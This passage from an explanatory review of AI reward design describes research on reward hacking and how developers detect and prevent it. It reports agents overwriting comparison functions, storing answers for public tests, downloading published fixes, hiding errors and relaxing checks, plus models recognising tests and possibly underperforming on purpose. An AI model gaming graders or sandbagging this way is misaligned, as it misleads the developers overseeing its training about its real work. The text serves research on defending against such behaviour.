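
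When Kenton and colleagues rewarded one version of the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured, it improved only slowly. Another version learned to classify solutions accurately when it had to judge them itself, so the difficulty lay in convincing the judge. Tests in mathematics may also make debate look more effective than it is elsewhere, because each answer is plainly right or wrong. A critic might find it easier to mislead a judge about the quality of an essay or a research plan.

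### Limiting what an untrusted agent can influence

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) examines how much information a designer should give an AI system that may be either helpful or hostile, when the designer cannot tell which and offers no reward. It does not try to make the system honest.

In their example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it doesn't, and not treating a patient is worth 0. The designer lets the AI use an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the treatment's success depends on it. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who would benefit, the AI reports this, and she treats only them, for an average payoff of 0.4. But a hostile AI could claim that the treatment works for nobody in the smaller group and for two-thirds of the larger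 one. This agrees with the known success rate, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the designer cannot detect the lie. She treats the larger group, none of whom benefit, and the average payoff is −0.6.

The designer can limit the damage from a lying AI by letting it distinguish only a small group of patients. Suppose the treatment works for 25% of patients and an attribute separates 1% of them from the rest. The AI cannot plausibly claim that most of the remaining 99% would benefit, so it can cause her to treat at most 1% of patients wrongly, but it can also help at most 1%. When the treatment's success rate is closer to half, she faces a worse trade-off because the AI has more ways to lie.

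Fudenberg and Liang's approach requires less knowledge of the agent than peer scoring or a corrective reward, because the designer does not need to know its beliefs or the size of its bias. The limit also holds whether or not the agent cares about scores. However, the designer loses much of what she could have learned from an honest system. The approach is also untested, and the limit holds only if the agent cannot get more information on its own, which is hard to ensure when it can search files and the internet.

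## Testing and revising rewards before and after agents exploit them

Market designers test rules on a small scale, simulate them, launch them and fix what goes wrong. Roth and Peranson ran their algorithm on old preference lists before any doctor relied on it, and the FCC rewrote its auction rules after bidders exploited them. AI developers can repeat this cycle much more often. They can run a training environment (a task, its tools and a grader) thousands of times a day and ask another AI model to look for ways to exploit it.

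### Searching for loopholes before training

In many coding environments, an agent must fix a bug in real software whose maintainers have already published the fix. The Chinese company Xiaomi found that its agents often looked for the published fix. Its report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to repair a testing tool but instead installed a newer release to read the fix in its source code.

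Xiaomi deleted later versions from each project's history, cleared out leftover files and restricted network access. It then ran a "hack agent", a model instructed to find any remaining way to exploit the reward. The agent found many exploits that the developers had not seen in training. They fixed these and reran the agent until it could not find an exploit in any environment.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a search by one model protects a grader against a stronger model. They first moved the grader to a separate environment that the agent could not alter. One copy of a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then attacked the grader, whose code it could see, and another copy wrote a repair. They accepted a repair only if known honest solutions still passed and a new honest attempt succeeded. The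 table shows the results when they told a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to cheat on 102 command-line tasks.

| Stage | Successful attacks, grader's code hidden | Successful attacks, grader's code visible | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate grader | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

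Attacking again after every repair helped. In one task, the attacker replaced a number-comparison function with one that did nothing. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, and the next attack overwrote that too. When the researchers collected up to 15 attacks and made only one repair, 83.3% of Opus 5's attacks still succeeded with the code visible.

Repairs can also cause honest solutions to be rejected. Without the checks on honest solutions, only 71.2% of honest attempts passed after the last round. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that 61.9% of the new tests a language model wrote to block known hacks also rejected the correct fix. An AI judge reported that one set of repairs had secured seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one.

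### Reading the highest-scoring work

Some loopholes appear only during training. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained teams of agents in 147 environments. Every one to three days, the developers checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions for warning signs and reconstructed the three best submissions in each environment to see what they really did. By the end, the developers had made 305 fixes.

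A very high score was often a sign that a submission had exploited the test. One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The best legitimate submission scored 289. An exploit scored 1,247 by running an existing compiler on the public test programs and storing the results in a table. In another task, a database server supposedly written in Rust started a second server written in Python.

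Identical scores across many sessions were another warning sign. In an environment for running WebAssembly programs, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly 28.74 points, the score an agent would get by printing "error" every time. In a graphics environment, 93% of the visible test programs were invalid, so an agent could score well by rejecting every program.

The developers repaired several such graders by subtracting the score an agent could get by guessing. One formula adds the share of valid cases an agent gets right to the share of invalid cases it gets right, then subtracts 1, so perfect work scores 1. An agent that rejects everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 on average.

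After developers blocked one exploit, agents often found another. When the developers removed the published fixes from the project histories in one environment, agents downloaded them from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged 0.58 points, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Similarly, after the FCC banned coded digits, bidders could still retaliate without them. Zarov and colleagues recommend repairs that prevent the whole class of hack. For the compiler task, this means generating new test programs for every submission so that a table of stored answers is useless.

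These audits show that the developers found many faults, but not how much fixing them improved the model, because the developers did not train a second model without the fixes.

### Keeping a grader out of training

A developer can also score an agent's work with a held-out grader, which is not used to compute the reward. If the training score rises while the held-out score falls, the agent has probably learned to exploit the training grader.

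Developers may want to use a good second grader to help set the reward itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an AI judge that examined every submission that passed the tests and gave no reward to those it classified as hacks. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes excluding confirmed hacks from training and using them to write new blocking rules. Xiaomi's grader also set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero, and the company reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training.

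That figure counts only the hacks the grader caught. Once a second grader affects the reward, an agent can learn to fool it too, so it no longer provides an independent measurement. A developer who still wants one needs a third grader, or people who read samples of the work.

### Over-optimisation

A proxy can become less reliable even when there is no single loophole to close. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored them with the large one. As they optimised further, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's rose, levelled off and then fell.

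They fitted simple curves to the true score. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of optimised answers has moved from the original model's. If the system generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gain in true quality is about *d*(α − β*d*). With reinforcement learning, it is about *d*(α − β log *d*). Here α measures how useful the proxy is at first, and β measures how quickly that usefulness declines.

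If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, keeping the best of about 6 answers gives *d* = 1 and a gain of 0.6. The best of about 150 gives *d* = 2 and a gain of 0.8, which is the peak. The best of 22,000 gives *d* = 3, and the gain falls back to 0.6, so generating thousands of extra answers makes the chosen answer worse. Larger proxy models reached higher peaks, but their gains also fell after the peak.

Kenton and colleagues' model passed such a peak when it trained without a critic. The main practical reason to have a held-out grader is to find this peak.

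Predicting when hacking will become noticeable would be better still, and *SimHack* (2026) aims to do so from a model's behavior before reinforcement learning starts. In one of its environments, the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each programming problem and counted how many used a loophole, because training cannot strengthen a hack that never occurs.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

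A developer can also build her doubts about the proxy into training. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that she knows the correlation *r* between the proxy and the true reward on the work of an existing "reference" agent. Many possible true rewards fit the same *r*, so the method trains the new agent to do as well as possible under whichever of them gives it the lowest score.

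Let *p* be the new agent's average proxy score, measured in standard deviations above the reference agent's average. Let χ² measure how differently the two agents behave. If an agent always does one thing that the reference agent does with probability *q*, χ² is 1/*q* − 1. The new agent's guaranteed improvement in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

*rp* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *p*²).

In the example of the clinic that scores summaries of letters, suppose the reference agent writes a good summary 50% of the time (scoring 0.7), writes a poor one 49% of the time (scoring 0.4) and copies out the letter 1% of the time (scoring 1.0). Suppose also that *r* is 0.8.

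| New agent's behaviour | Proxy score *p* | χ² | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes a good summary | 0.92 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Always copies the letter | 2.85 | 99 | −3.44 |

The proxy scores copying above good summaries, but the guarantee is much stronger for good summaries. The reference agent copies so rarely that copying could be terrible with little effect on the correlation. The method therefore gives less weight to high scores for unusual behaviour.

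Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference agent. In the table, a true reward of zero means the agent did as well as the reference agent.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, new method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
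| Blood sugar control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot answers | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The new method improved the worst-case scores on all four tasks, as expected, since it optimises them. Its results on the true reward were mixed. On the pandemic task, ORPO's agent earned less true reward than the reference agent, which is reward hacking by the paper's definition, and the new method avoided this. But the new method lost about a quarter of the true reward in traffic control and a third for chatbot answers.

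The method also needs a good value of *r*, which a developer rarely knows. In a fifth task, about watering tomatoes, the reference agent earned a true reward of 5.96. The new method earned 8.24 when *r* was 0.4, but only 0.13 when *r* was 0.1 and 0.37 when *r* was 0.9. Wilson objected to mechanisms that rely on knowledge the designer does not have, and his objection applies here too.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) takes a related approach, discounting the reward wherever value estimates or raters disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but the tests used small simulated tasks and artificial raters.

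### Reward shaping as a game

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the true objective as the reward can be a mistake, even when that objective is known. The paper treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer first commits to a reward and the language model then responds by balancing that reward against a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. With a penalty of standard strength, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times *e* raised to the power of its reward.

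Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designer uses these values as rewards, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%, and the user gets an average value of 1.23. If she sets the rewards at 0 and 3 instead, the share rises to 69% and the average value to 1.69. Exaggerating the user's preferences works better because the model's original tendencies weaken the effect of the rewards.

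She could offer an enormous reward, but this would push the model far from its original behaviour, where hacking and incoherent answers become more likely. Wang and colleagues therefore cap the reward at a maximum *B*. They prove that the best reward under this cap gives *B* to every answer whose value is above a cut-off and nothing to those below it. The cut-off equals the average value of the model's answers under this reward. In the example, that is 1.69, so the neutral answer gets 3 and the slanted one gets 0.

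They tested a smoothed version that steers a model as it writes, without changing its weights. Average scores rose by 0.10 to 0.32 points in all six comparisons with unshaped rewards. GPT-4, used as a held-out judge, rated the new answers at least as good in 59% to 75% of cases. These percentages include ties, so they overstate the improvement.

An all-or-nothing reward addresses a different danger from Carroll's advice to pay a steady share of the value produced, so the two need not conflict. Carroll's employer fears methods she has not thought of, while Wang and colleagues' designer can value every answer and only has to overcome the model's habits. If the values she assigns are a flawed proxy, a reward that exaggerates them also exaggerates their flaws.

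### Should a grader be simple?

Unlike a bidder, an agent in training doesn't need to understand the rules, so the reason to use a simple grader is that its developer can check it.

In Xiaomi's cybersecurity tasks, for example, the agent has to construct an input that triggers a particular known flaw in a program. The grader checks only whether the error type and crash location match the original report. It always gives the same verdict on the same input, whereas AI judges sometimes gave different verdicts.

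Few tasks have such a complete test. Rajan examined 873 coding attempts from a public training set that had passed their tests but differed from the correct fix. An AI reviewer, using the results of running the code, judged 6.9% of them wrong. One contained a table of answers and code to look them up when it detected the test's random numbers. Xiaomi found that models trained on test results alone increasingly hid errors and relaxed checks to make their code pass. When it added a grader that ranked passing solutions on five aspects of quality, the models wrote smaller and more precise changes.

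Extra criteria give an agent more to exploit, but how much it can gain depends on how the developer combines them. For some tasks, Xiaomi multiplies the test result (0 or 1) by a score for the solution and a score for how the agent worked. A passing solution with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earns 0.72, and a failing one earns nothing. If Xiaomi averaged the three numbers instead, an agent could fail the test and still earn up to two-thirds of the full reward by appearing to do good work.

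Partial credit can go wrong in the same way. In a chemistry environment that Zarov and colleagues describe, agents had to work out which ingredients produce a given molecule, and the grader rewarded similarity to the right answer. Submitting the molecule as its own ingredient scored 0.67, more than wrong answers from genuine attempts earned on average.

There is less direct evidence on rubrics, the lists of criteria that an AI judge applies, though Rajan cites work in which models exploited rubrics written by language models. Programs that check scientific results have been fairly reliable. An agent spent up to an hour attacking each of 61 tasks graded this way and never succeeded. But when Rajan corrupted correct results, 5 of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong ones. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table. Developers should test graders with both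 attacks and corrupted answers, because the two reveal different weaknesses.

### Simulated participants

Market designers have long used simulated participants to test rules, and newer methods also use them to find rules. Andrea Tacchetti and colleagues describe this approach in *Deep mechanism design* (2025). Researchers record how people play an economic game, train programs to imitate them, and use reinforcement learning to search for the rule that works best with these simulated players. They then test the rule with new people. In a 2022 experiment by Raphael Koster and colleagues, people played a game in which they invested in a common fund and voted on how to share the proceeds. A rule found this way won more votes than several standard ones.

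Simulated players may be misleading if a new rule leads to behaviour that the original players never showed. AI developers have an advantage because they can test a grader on the same kind of agent that it will grade in training. The hack agents of Xiaomi and of Zeng and colleagues are simulated players of this kind.

Developers can also test how a trained system responds to invented situations before they release it. Zarov and colleagues gave their teams of agents three scenarios that tested whether they would resist wrongdoing and report it. Almost all the agents refused to do harm at every stage of training. But as training went on, they reported a planned takeover and a cyberattack to people outside the team less often, which a developer who looked only at refusals would have missed. The researchers suspect that reporting fell because training never rewarded it, though they did not test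 that explanation.

### Recognised tests and stronger successors

Tests like these rely on an agent behaving as it would in real use, but some of the models that Højmark and colleagues studied recognised that they were being tested. A search for loopholes is less vulnerable to this, because the developer asks the model to cheat and can check whether it succeeded. But a model that deliberately underperformed could still leave loopholes unreported. Penalties have a similar weakness. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalising detected hacks did not suppress undetected ones in small environments tuned to show the problem.

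Each repair also has to withstand more capable models. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 attack 49 coding tasks, and it found a wrong solution that passed the tests in 22.4% of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same instructions, did so in 57.8%. Both attackers saw part of the correct fix, which an agent in training would not see. Without that information, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. After engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks in the coding test SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet 5.5 could still hack 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. Zeng and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because a weaker model's repairs stopped many of a stronger model's attacks.

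Closing a loophole may also not be enough. A model that has earned rewards from it may keep trying to exploit it after it is gone, like Gui's models that went on searching for leaked answers. The developer then has to repair the model as well as the grader, or retrain from a copy saved before the hacking began.
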